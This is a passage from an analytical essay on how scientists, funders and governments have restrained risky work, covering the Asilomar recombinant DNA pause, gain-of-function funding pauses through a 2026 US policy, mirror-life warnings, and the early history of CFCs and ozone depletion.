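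The academy put Berg in charge. He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 17, 1974, where one of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. On July 18 they released the Berg letter, signed by eleven scientists. The signers asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and attaching DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could multiply. Experiments that put animal genes into bacteria could continue, but the signers wanted researchers to weigh them carefully. They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

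The first general restraint therefore came about ten months after the risk was recognized. In those months, researchers put toad genes into *E. coli* and prepared to do the same with fruit-fly genes.

About 150 scientists met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California. Watson, who had helped launch the pause, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions, and Maxine Singer of the NIH asked what had changed in six months. When one panel proposed strict rules, a British bacteriologist asked which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they probably had too little.

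On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for accidents and that a government agency might write the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement. The organizers drafted a statement overnight, and around noon Berg asked for a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who objected to approving a text without seeing its wording. The statement allowed most work to resume with safeguards but deferred some experiments.

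The day after the conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on June 23, 1976, almost two years after the Berg letter. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment.

### Why the pause held

The pause lasted seven months, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists universally observed it. They had little to give up, because the Berg letter covered only two kinds of experiment and everyone knew that a meeting would reconsider the matter within months.

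The field was also tiny, with only a handful of scientists worldwide doing such work at the time, according to Russell (1984), *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, a doctoral thesis that covers 32 countries. The NIH paid for most of the American research and gave grants to some leading European laboratories. Anyone who broke the pause would soon have had to ask a panel of colleagues for more money. Scientists also earn their reputations by publishing first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have meant admitting to it.

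Dangerous work can therefore stop without an order from a central authority. But these laboratories were independent mainly in choosing what to study. Many depended on the same funder, which could withhold support, as the US government later did with some virus research. This fits Parson's point that public funding makes research easier to control. Researchers who did not want to publish would also have had less reason to comply.

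Growth in the number of laboratories would by itself have made the pause harder to repeat. Russell's figures for around 1980 add up to at least 250 laboratories in 26 countries. By the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse, if each laboratory independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking a pause, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with ten laboratories and 92 percent with 250.

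Scientists' self-restraint was showing signs of strain well before 1980. At a meeting of about 100 scientists in Oxford in July 1975, some reportedly conceded that colleagues had already started work while Britain was still preparing its rules. The Dutch government was so cautious that for a time nearly all Dutch work used DNA prepared in foreign laboratories or took place in them. An American scientist later gave experimental treatments to people in Israel and Italy, violating NIH guidelines that were meant to apply to American institutions abroad.

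### Making the work safer

The restrictions gave researchers a selfish reason to work on safety, because a safer organism could let them resume a blocked experiment. At Asilomar, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some specialists in viruses that infect bacteria feared that the rules would favor a rival method. They worked late that night and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning.

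The 1976 guidelines required scientists to use weakened *E. coli* for some experiments. Only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had answered the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum, promising to stop his own experiments of the letter's first type and not to begin any of its second. After Asilomar, his group bred a strain that could not live without nutrients supplied in the laboratory. They named it χ1776 after the American bicentennial, and the NIH approved it in 1976. Many researchers found it awkward to grow, but it allowed them to continue their experiments.

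Testing the danger itself took longer, partly because, as Fredrickson points out, the restricted experiments were the ones most likely to show whether the restrictions were necessary. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to turn into a dangerous pathogen. NIH scientists, including Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, then gave bacteria the DNA of a virus that infects mice. Their results, published in 1979, showed that mice that ate the live bacteria did not catch the virus, and that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. These results eased one of the worst fears, that a cancer virus could spread through gut bacteria, but the experiments did not test what a toxin gene might do.

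In 1978 the NIH lifted its outright bans on recombinant DNA experiments, though several still needed special approval. In January 1979 it eased the requirements for work with *E. coli* because no such experiment had caused harm. Revisions in 1978 and 1980 freed about a third of all recombinant DNA work from restrictions, according to Teichmann's *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). By the mid-1980s nearly 90 percent of experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. The strict rules had lasted nearly four years after Asilomar. The NIH relaxed them mainly because no evidence of danger appeared, although most of the reassurance came from experiments that had gone ahead without accidents.

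### Britain's committees and the reach of the law

Britain had a recent reason to take laboratory accidents seriously. In 1973 a technician caught smallpox after watching an experiment in a London laboratory, and two people who had visited a neighboring hospital patient died. A government working party was already studying dangerous organisms when the Berg letter appeared in *Nature* on July 19, 1974. A week later the government announced a committee under Lord Ashby to examine the new techniques. That month, according to Russell, the Medical Research Council sent its laboratory directors confidential letters that in effect banned those experiments.

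| Step | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First pause | July 1974, at the request of scientists | July 1974, by letter from a public funder |
| First expert proposals | February 1975 (Asilomar) | About January 1975 (Ashby) |
| Detailed rules | June 1976 | August 1976 (Williams) |
| Central advisory committee begins work | February 1975 | December 1976 |
| National legal duty on private laboratories | None | August 1978 |

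The Ashby committee took only five months, and its report was hasty. It recommended that work continue with rigorous safeguards, but it did not rank experiments by risk and wrongly suggested that most experiments on plants needed no special precautions. A second committee, under Sir Robert Williams, consulted trade unions and industry as well as scientists, and wrote a full code of practice. Britain therefore issued detailed rules about two months after the United States, where the NIH had also put interim rules in place the day after Asilomar.

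Britain's controls had much greater legal reach than America's. The American guidelines applied only to institutions that received federal money, and the worst penalty for breaking them was losing that money. The few firms in the field mostly complied, but no federal law required them to. Congress passed none of the more than a dozen bills introduced to regulate the research. Teichmann attributes this partly to lobbying by drug manufacturers, patent lawyers and scientists who feared that the United States would lose its lead.

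British officials could use a 1974 workplace safety law. From August 1, 1978, every laboratory, including company laboratories, had to notify both the safety inspectorate and a new Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group before starting recombinant DNA work. The group had 19 members, including four trade unionists and four representatives of the public. It judged each proposal on the experiment, the building and the skill of the staff, and so built up a kind of case law. It could change its advice as knowledge improved, whereas the NIH had to revise its guidelines.

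The law took four years, partly because the first official definition of genetic manipulation was broad enough to cover making yogurt. In the meantime, laboratories cooperated voluntarily and had submitted 102 proposals by February 1978. Once the law was in place, laboratories had a legal duty to notify, but no regulation required them to follow the group's advice. The inspectorate could enforce general safety law, though its officials doubted that prosecutions would be easy.

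A second smallpox outbreak showed the danger of scientists relying on one another's reputations. In 1976 an inspector visited a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University for a separate committee of experts on dangerous organisms. The inspector overlooked the lack of an airlock and a shower because the head of the laboratory was a respected virologist and a professional acquaintance. In 1978 a photographer who worked at the university died of smallpox. Officials later followed the example of the genetic manipulation group and added trade unionists to the committee.

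Some American cities regulated recombinant DNA research when Congress did not. On the evening that the NIH released its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A citizens' board met twice a week that autumn, and in February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that went further than the federal guidelines by requiring, for example, regular inspections of laboratories. Cambridge had binding rules 18 months before Britain did, but they applied only within the city limits.

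### The Soviet Union and China

The Berg letter addressed researchers throughout the world, and five scientists from Moscow attended Asilomar. As the meeting closed, their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

Soviet leaders had already committed the new techniques to a secret weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs the decision mostly from former employees' accounts, because the government's documents remain classified. Soviet biology was far behind the West, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had enforced the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Communist Party's leadership, seems to have seen weapons as the quickest way to get money for modern biology. He supposedly complained that nobody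 would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The leaders decided sometime between 1969 and 1971, and a decree followed in 1973, the year of the Gordon Conference. The program lasted about twenty years, in violation of the international treaty banning biological weapons.

The Moscow institute of bioorganic chemistry that now bears Ovchinnikov's name helped carry out the decree. A later director has confirmed its role, though he described the purpose as protecting the country from biological threats. Two of the five Soviet scientists at Asilomar came from this institute, but their attendance is not evidence that they knew about the weapons work.

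The Soviet government also adopted civilian rules, drawing on the American and British ones. According to Russell, they applied to industry as well as universities, and inspectors had legal power to stop work that broke them. On paper, they were stronger than the American guidelines. But by 1980 they covered only six known laboratories, all doing fairly low-risk work, while the state ran a much larger program in secret. The Soviet case is strong evidence that a central authority can redirect scientists quickly, but that its power to restrain them does little when it wants the dangerous work done. The Western pause could not have reached a secret military laboratory either. In the United States, a presidential decision had ended the offensive program in 1969, before the biologists began to organize.

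China had much less research to restrain. Lysenko's theories had damaged Chinese genetics too, and according to the National Academies, the Cultural Revolution then brought it to a standstill, along with most other science. The Asilomar participant list includes nobody from mainland China. A 2026 conference paper, *Biosafety as Political Discourse and Diplomatic Symbol*, uses Chinese and American archives to follow Chinese geneticists from 1974 to 1979. Their political experiences made them more skeptical of the safety debate than their Western colleagues were. By 1978, some American officials saw the development of safety guidelines as a sign that China was joining a US-aligned world order. Diplomacy therefore seems to have helped bring the rules to China, but the paper's summary doesn't show how closely laboratories there followed them.

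### Weapons, ethics and the public

Critics objected to Asilomar's narrow membership during the meeting. Berg had chosen the participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. On the third day the organizers handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the final statement, later regretted the absence of ecologists.

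The organizers also limited the agenda to accidents, leaving out whether people should alter living things at all and how a government might use the techniques in war. The Ashby committee mentioned biological warfare but declined to discuss it because it was outside its remit. Russell finds this odd, since the government had asked the committee to assess potential hazards. These omissions look worse now that the Soviet biological weapons program is public knowledge.

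Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* goes further, arguing that the scientists' self-policing was a small part of a much longer process and that responsible rules came from negotiations with people outside science, such as the Cambridge board. After the ordinance passed, Cambridge became a center of the biotechnology industry, which suggests that public scrutiny need not drive research away. But Cambridge is a single case and has two famous universities, so its example cannot show that scrutiny caused the success.

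Asilomar's defenders reply that a small group acting early was better than a representative group acting late. Berg has said that the technology may owe much of its success to scientists' early caution, and that their efforts did much to calm the public. Others could also still join the debate after the conference. In 1978 the government added members of the public to the NIH's advisory committee. Fredrickson had feared that they would not understand the science, but he came to think that they had reduced the political tension.

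Alexander Rich, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said at a symposium marking Asilomar's tenth anniversary that many colleagues considered the conference an overreaction to imaginary risks. By his estimate, researchers had done between 100,000 and a million experiments without, as another scientist put it, "a sniffle."

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary summit. The historian Luis Campos, one of its organizers, described three rival accounts of the original meeting: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elite's attempt to avoid outside regulation. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the organizers tried to correct the first meeting's omissions by inviting social scientists, policymakers, artists and 60 younger leaders, and by putting biological weapons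 on the program. Yousif Shamoo, who was in the group on pathogens and weapons, wanted a clear statement condemning offensive biological weapons.

The wider agenda made agreement harder. Participants drafted statements, called "entreaties," to sign individually after they went home, and the organizers would publish any that at least 30 people supported by name. Some participants were frustrated that the summit did not get further. The 1975 meeting produced interim rules within a day, partly because its participants did the experiments themselves, had one narrow question and knew that the NIH was waiting for an answer. That supports the defenders' view that a narrow meeting can restrain laboratories faster. But the narrow meeting left other questions out, and a discussion of weapons had to wait fifty years.

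### Mirror life

A more recent warning, about mirror bacteria, is a test of whether scientists can stop before anyone has the means to do harm. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life generally uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and with few natural predators it might spread through the environment.

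On December 12, 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) published a warning in *Science* along with a 299-page technical report. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), they asked funders not to support the creation of mirror life and researchers to pause work toward it. Like Berg, some were giving up their own plans. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it.

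Nobody appears to have defied them. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no group was known to be building a mirror organism, although European, American and Chinese funders had supported earlier work, some of it as late as 2019. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to make a mirror organism in ten to thirty years.

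Two years of compliance is weaker evidence than it seems, because scientists have given up very little so far. In 1974 the Berg letter called on researchers to postpone experiments they could have done that month. A biologist who forgoes mirror life today gives up something that might not have worked for decades. The temptation may grow as work on individual mirror molecules, which could make useful medicines, brings a whole mirror organism closer. Scientists will then have to agree on which intermediate steps to forgo, and a laboratory that takes one may have a good medical reason.

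The scientists who warned about mirror life have involved governments and security experts earlier than Berg's group did. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international group to recommend how governments and scientific institutions can prevent mirror life. Some of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that voluntary restraint is not enough. They find it hard to see how anyone could stop a determined attacker once the technology exists, so they want policies in place before then.

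## Gain-of-function research: whether a government funder can stop work faster

The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research held partly because many laboratories depended on the NIH for money, though the agency did not order it. Since 2014 the US government has twice tried to stop experiments on dangerous pathogens by cutting off their funding. These two attempts show how fast a funder can act when it uses its control over money directly.

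A gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Such changes happen all the time in nature, and biologists also make them for medicine and energy research. The dispute concerns the small part of this work that might make a pathogen more harmful, more easily spread or better able to get past people's immunity. The term entered public debate in 2011, when two NIH-funded research groups announced that they had made forms of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could pass between mammals.

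Flu viruses mutate constantly, and supporters of the research argue that knowing which mutations are dangerous helps health officials decide which wild strains to watch and which vaccines to stockpile. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Supporters argue that only an experiment can prove that a wild virus could start to do so.

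Opponents reply that an accident or theft could release a virus to which few people are immune, and that the research has not led to vaccines or drugs. They prefer computer models, experiments with weakened viruses, and work on vaccines that protect against many strains. Some would allow the riskier experiments only if no safer method could bring the same benefit. No single US body collects all reports of laboratory accidents, so estimates of the chance of an escape are based on little data, which makes it difficult to compare the risks and benefits.

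### The researchers paused first

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both groups, announced a 60-day pause in experiments on how H5N1 might spread between mammals, which they eventually extended to a year. The pause began within months of the first announcements, but it was voluntary. It covered a type of experiment and listed no projects, so its effect is hard to measure.

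On March 29, 2012, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to review research that made certain dangerous agents more lethal or transmissible. If milder measures were inadequate, an agency could classify the research or end its funding, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), a think tank. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that further rules, which covered H5N1, followed on February 21, 2013. The researchers had ended their pause that January, but advised colleagues in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, to wait until the US government had decided on its conditions.

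### The funding pause of 2014

After several accidents with dangerous pathogens at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, the White House announced on October 17 that the government would pause new funding for certain gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) notified applicants the same day in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The White House also asked scientists already doing such work, whoever paid for it, to stop voluntarily.

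Deciding which existing projects the pause covered took longer. The NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions and asked the investigators to assess their own experiments. In a list of questions and answers, its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), warned that the number could change after these discussions. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, later put the total at 21. Ten of these received exceptions over the following years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, so the pause stopped only 11 projects for its full length.

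The pause lasted 38 months. The White House science office issued guidance in January 2017. HHS published a working framework based on it that December, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. The framework required extra review before the department funded work expected to create or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Experts welcomed it, though some told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease center, that it left open how to publish results responsibly (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). Klotz and Koblentz, two scientists who advise an arms control group, counted six years of debate between the bird flu experiments and the framework.

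In the 1970s the NIH issued its guidelines 23 months after the scientists' pause began. One reason for the difference may be that a whole new field was waiting for the rules in 1974. In 2014 only a few groups were waiting, and about half of them got exceptions, so fewer people had a reason to hurry the government.

HHS was the only agency to adopt such a review process, which did not cover work without federal funding. HHS also did not publish its reviewers' assessments or say how many proposals, if any, researchers withdrew after referral, so outsiders cannot tell how much work the process prevented.

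Even with federally funded work, someone had to recognize that a project fell under the rules. The NIH funded a study of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some critics argue that the 2014 pause should have stopped the study and that HHS should later have reviewed it. Others say that it did not make any virus more transmissible, and the NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the review rules applied. The dispute became much more bitter after COVID-19. In December 2024 a House subcommittee concluded that the pandemic probably began with a laboratory or research accident, while its minority members thought a natural origin was also still plausible.

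### An order overnight and a rule long overdue

In May 2024 the White House science office published a policy that merged the 2017 guidance with older rules on research that people could misuse. Institutions had a year to prepare before the policy took effect on May 6, 2025. The day before that deadline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two days after the order, the NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

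Stopping existing work took longer than refusing new applications. On June 18, 44 days after the order, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end funding for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding everywhere else. It allowed no exceptions and gave grantees until June 30 to check their own projects. By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, about twice as many as the 2014 pause affected. Its deputy director had flagged another 172 for possible suspension, according to the Treatment Action Group (2025), an HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C research and advocacy organization.

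The 120 days ran out on September 2, 2025. The replacement policy is dated July 20, 2026, 321 days late, and the White House released it on July 28. The release did not restart the suspended work, because suspensions continue until agencies have issued their own guidance and a new national review body exists. The policy set deadlines of mid-October for the review body, mid-November for guidance to institutions, and mid-January 2027 for institutions to set up their own committees. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries from as late as November 16, 2026, still described the NIH's flagged projects as paused.

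| Restraint | Work stopped | Time until working rules | Who was outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, January 2012 | One kind of bird flu experiment | 13 months | Anyone who chose not to join |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | 21 projects, 10 of them later excepted | 38 months | Work without federal money |
| HHS framework, December 2017 | No published figure | In force at once | Other agencies' grantees and work without federal money |
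| 2024 policy | None | The NIH dropped it after the 2025 order | Work without federal money |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | More than 40 awards | Over 18 months, and unfinished in mid-November 2026 | Work without federal money |

The government could stop new funding within a day or two, but it took years to decide to do so. The bird flu experiments became public in 2011, and the scientists paused their work within months. The government began reviewing such projects in 2012 but cut off funding only in late 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories. The independent researchers therefore paused sooner after the risk was recognized than the government that funded them, although the government's pause covered more viruses.

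Ordering a stop is also much easier than writing a rule, because a president can halt payments with one signature, while a rule requires many agencies to agree on which experiments to allow. The July 2026 policy gives tasks to health, agriculture, intelligence and diplomatic officials, and the White House must clear every agency's plan. Delay also does these officials little harm, since it mostly affects the scientists whose work has stopped. That probably helps explain why a 120-day deadline slipped by more than ten months.

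### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Under the policy, research is dangerous gain-of-function research if it could cause serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, and if it seeks, achieves or carries a "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes. These are making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or a vaccine against it, making it resist treatment or escape detection, helping it survive or spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making hosts more susceptible, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. The ban on making agents more harmful expressly includes creating mirror organisms.

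The government will not fund research that meets this definition. Research counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if experts judge that it has a "non-trivial likelihood" of leading to one of the outcomes. An agency can fund it only after the national body has reviewed it to make sure it does not meet the full definition. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for a declared emergency or a matter critical to national security. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a banned foreign partner. The policy also bans federal money for any life sciences research in countries of concern, and allows riskier work in other foreign countries only where oversight is adequate.

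Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the denials each year. A researcher whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Institutions must also agree that government payments depend on their compliance, so those that make false statements can be sued for fraud.

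These penalties will probably make scientists overcautious, because a researcher who wrongly reports a harmless project loses some months, while one who wrongly clears a dangerous project could lose five years of funding. Extra reviews also stop some good work, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. A harmless project that someone flags must now get past a university committee, the funding agency and the national body.

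### Tuberculosis and the breadth of the definition

The 2025 suspensions show that a broad definition can lead a funder to stop work that few people would call reckless. At least 22 of the suspended awards were for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group. Twelve of these were listed as making an agent resist treatment. The group says that most of the studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs or survives in the body, and that some aimed to weaken it. If that is right, an order meant to make research safer also stopped some work on a disease that kills more than a million people a year.

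The NIH's staff had proposed a shorter list, but Matthew Memoli, the deputy director, overruled them and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had considered safe. The agency defended this in a post that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduced, arguing that the staff should have listed every project that might qualify and that a final decision on each would come later under the new oversight policy. Pausing every doubtful project is a reasonable way to handle a possible pandemic if a decision follows quickly, but it is much harder to defend when the decision is still pending after more than a year.

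In a letter on behalf of 40 organizations, the American Society for Microbiology, or ASM (2025), objected that the NIH had halted types of tuberculosis experiments that laboratories had conducted safely for more than 40 years. It also feared that the suspensions would drive researchers out of their fields. ASM (2026) called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and the penalties high. The policy's wording supports the complaint about ambiguity, since it explains what "non-trivial likelihood" means but never defines "substantial risk".

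Some long-standing advocates of stricter control share part of this worry. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had called for more oversight for years and cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* summarizes a 2026 article reporting his view that the ways officials could carry out the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

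The administration banned some experiments mainly because it believes their possible benefits do not justify their risks in any circumstances, at home or abroad. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, described the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), he added that work with biological agents can be risky even with strong safeguards. That point addresses critics who want to rely on better laboratories, but it doesn't settle the dispute over tuberculosis, which is about whether those experiments were dangerous at all. The policy allows the development of essential medical products and defenses against biological weapons.

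### Whether the work moves elsewhere

In 2023, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. None of the funding restraints since 2014 could directly stop a company that took no federal money. According to the July 2026 policy, only a new law could end all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. The policy uses federal grants as indirect pressure. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, and those that receive none may find it harder to get federal money later. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would go further and cut off all federal research grants to any institution that does dangerous gain-of-function research.

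The 2025 order also led to new rules for companies that make DNA to order, which could become a useful point of control. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the rules apply only to buyers with federal grants. NIH grantees have until July 2027 to comply.

Critics of funding bans often warn that the work will move to companies or other countries, and the Congressional Research Service raises this as a possibility. Gryphon's figure shows how much research lies beyond the funder's control, but it is weak evidence of whether work moves, because it covers all kinds of pathogen research and predates the 2025 order. A direct test would follow the scientists on the suspended projects and see where they work, who pays them and what they publish. There were 21 projects in 2014 and more than 40 awards in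 2025, few enough to trace almost by hand.

A move abroad would matter most if other countries had looser rules. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH science policy official, told a Senate committee that American oversight was arguably the most rigorous in the world, though she had helped run that system (Wolinetz, 2024). She may be right about many countries, but China's rules apply more widely. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Organizations must obtain approval or register before doing high- or medium-risk work, whoever funds it, and a person who does forbidden research can receive a lifetime ban. On paper, a private laboratory in China therefore has less freedom than one in the United States that takes no federal money. Enforcement is harder to judge from outside, since the same government runs many of the laboratories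 and, as in 2003, controls much of what the public learns about them.

Funding rules have one advantage over a national law, because they can apply to work the government funds abroad. American grants let the NIH set conditions on research in Wuhan and in Rotterdam, where one of the bird flu groups was based. The agency loses that influence when it stops paying a foreign laboratory. If the laboratory finds another source of money, a funding ban can leave the American government with less control over the foreign work that worries it most.

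### Money for safer methods

A funder that stops dangerous research could give the same money to scientists who study the problem more safely. The 2014 pause did lead to some safety research, since the NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the paused work. But even if the NIH had moved all the money from the 11 projects that stayed stopped into safer methods, the shift would not be visible across an agency that supports tens of thousands of grants. It might be visible in a field as small as laboratory biosafety, so it would be better to count grants in that field before and after 2014.

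The later restraints show little sign of a planned shift. The July 2026 policy creates review committees and requires annual training, but it sets aside no money for safer alternatives. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued that August, proposed extending the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines to all biological hazards, which would change the safety rules without funding research into better ones. The Congressional Research Service had listed support for safer methods and biosafety research as an option for Congress in March 2025, two months before the order. In July 2025 the microbiologists' society asked for money for laboratory safety and training. A year later its strategy chief, Allen Segal, was still arguing for investment in facilities and training in an interview for CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

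## The ozone layer: whether competing firms turn to safer products unprompted

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The firms that made or used them paid for the research into safer replacements, apart from some work by armed forces from the late 1980s. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, knows of no grant or subsidy program for that purpose. The episode is therefore a good test of whether competition alone leads firms to safer products.

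CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, they are barely toxic, and they were cheap to make. After chemists at General Motors identified them as refrigerants in 1928, manufacturers also put them in spray cans, foams and the solvents that clean circuit boards. They are so stable that they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that ultraviolet light there would split chlorine atoms off them. In the simplest case, each atom then takes part in two reactions:

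Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another, so one chlorine atom can destroy a very large number of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Molina and Rowland held a press conference and called for a ban on CFCs in hairspray, deodorant and similar products, so recognition of the risk dates from 1974.

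| Date | Event | Years since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | 0 |
| 1975 | First large American company drops CFCs from its sprays | 1 |
| 1978 | US agencies ban nonessential CFC sprays | 4 |
| About 1981 | DuPont stops its research on substitutes | 7 |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | 11 |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports worldwide limits | 12 |
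| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs | 14 |

### Spray cans changed before the law

American companies began removing CFCs from spray cans before federal law required it. In 1975 the household-products company SC Johnson announced it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Gillette and others followed with pumps, sticks and hydrocarbon sprays, which they advertised as safe for the ozone layer. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate the chemicals. By 1978, when federal agencies banned nonessential spray uses, almost every American company had switched, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*.

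Boycotts had given these companies a reason to switch quickly, and Dugoua calls the early moves essentially free because cheap alternatives such as pump sprays already existed. European manufacturers, who faced less pressure at home, denied that alternatives were available, even though the sprays they sold in the United States after the ban contained no CFCs. They had the technology, so customer pressure and regulation probably explain the difference.

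The firms that made CFCs had more to lose. They paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the theory. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer, estimated that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for that research.

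DuPont and its competitors helped pay for that answer. In 1972, two years before the warning, DuPont invited other producers to discuss what happened to their chemicals in the environment. Nineteen companies eventually joined the resulting program, which spent at least $20 million on research at universities and government laboratories. The research also gave the companies a reason to ask for delay. Firms can therefore share the cost of studying a hazard without being ordered to, at least when there are few of them and each has a large business at stake.

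New uses in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up for the lost spray market, and by 1986 world CFC production had returned to its mid-1970s level.

### DuPont's first search for substitutes

DuPont began looking for substitutes soon after the warning. The best candidates had structures like those of CFCs but less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common refrigerant, with hydrogen gives a hydrochlorofluorocarbon called HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives a hydrofluorocarbon, HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Chemists had known of such compounds since the 1930s, but they lacked cheap ways to make most of them, evidence that the compounds were not toxic, and equipment that could run on them.

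In 1980 the company published its findings that several compounds would work in some uses. It then stopped the program. Drawing on Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations, Dugoua dates the end of such programs to about 1981 and reports that manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." This decision fits well with Acemoglu's argument about why markets neglect alternatives.

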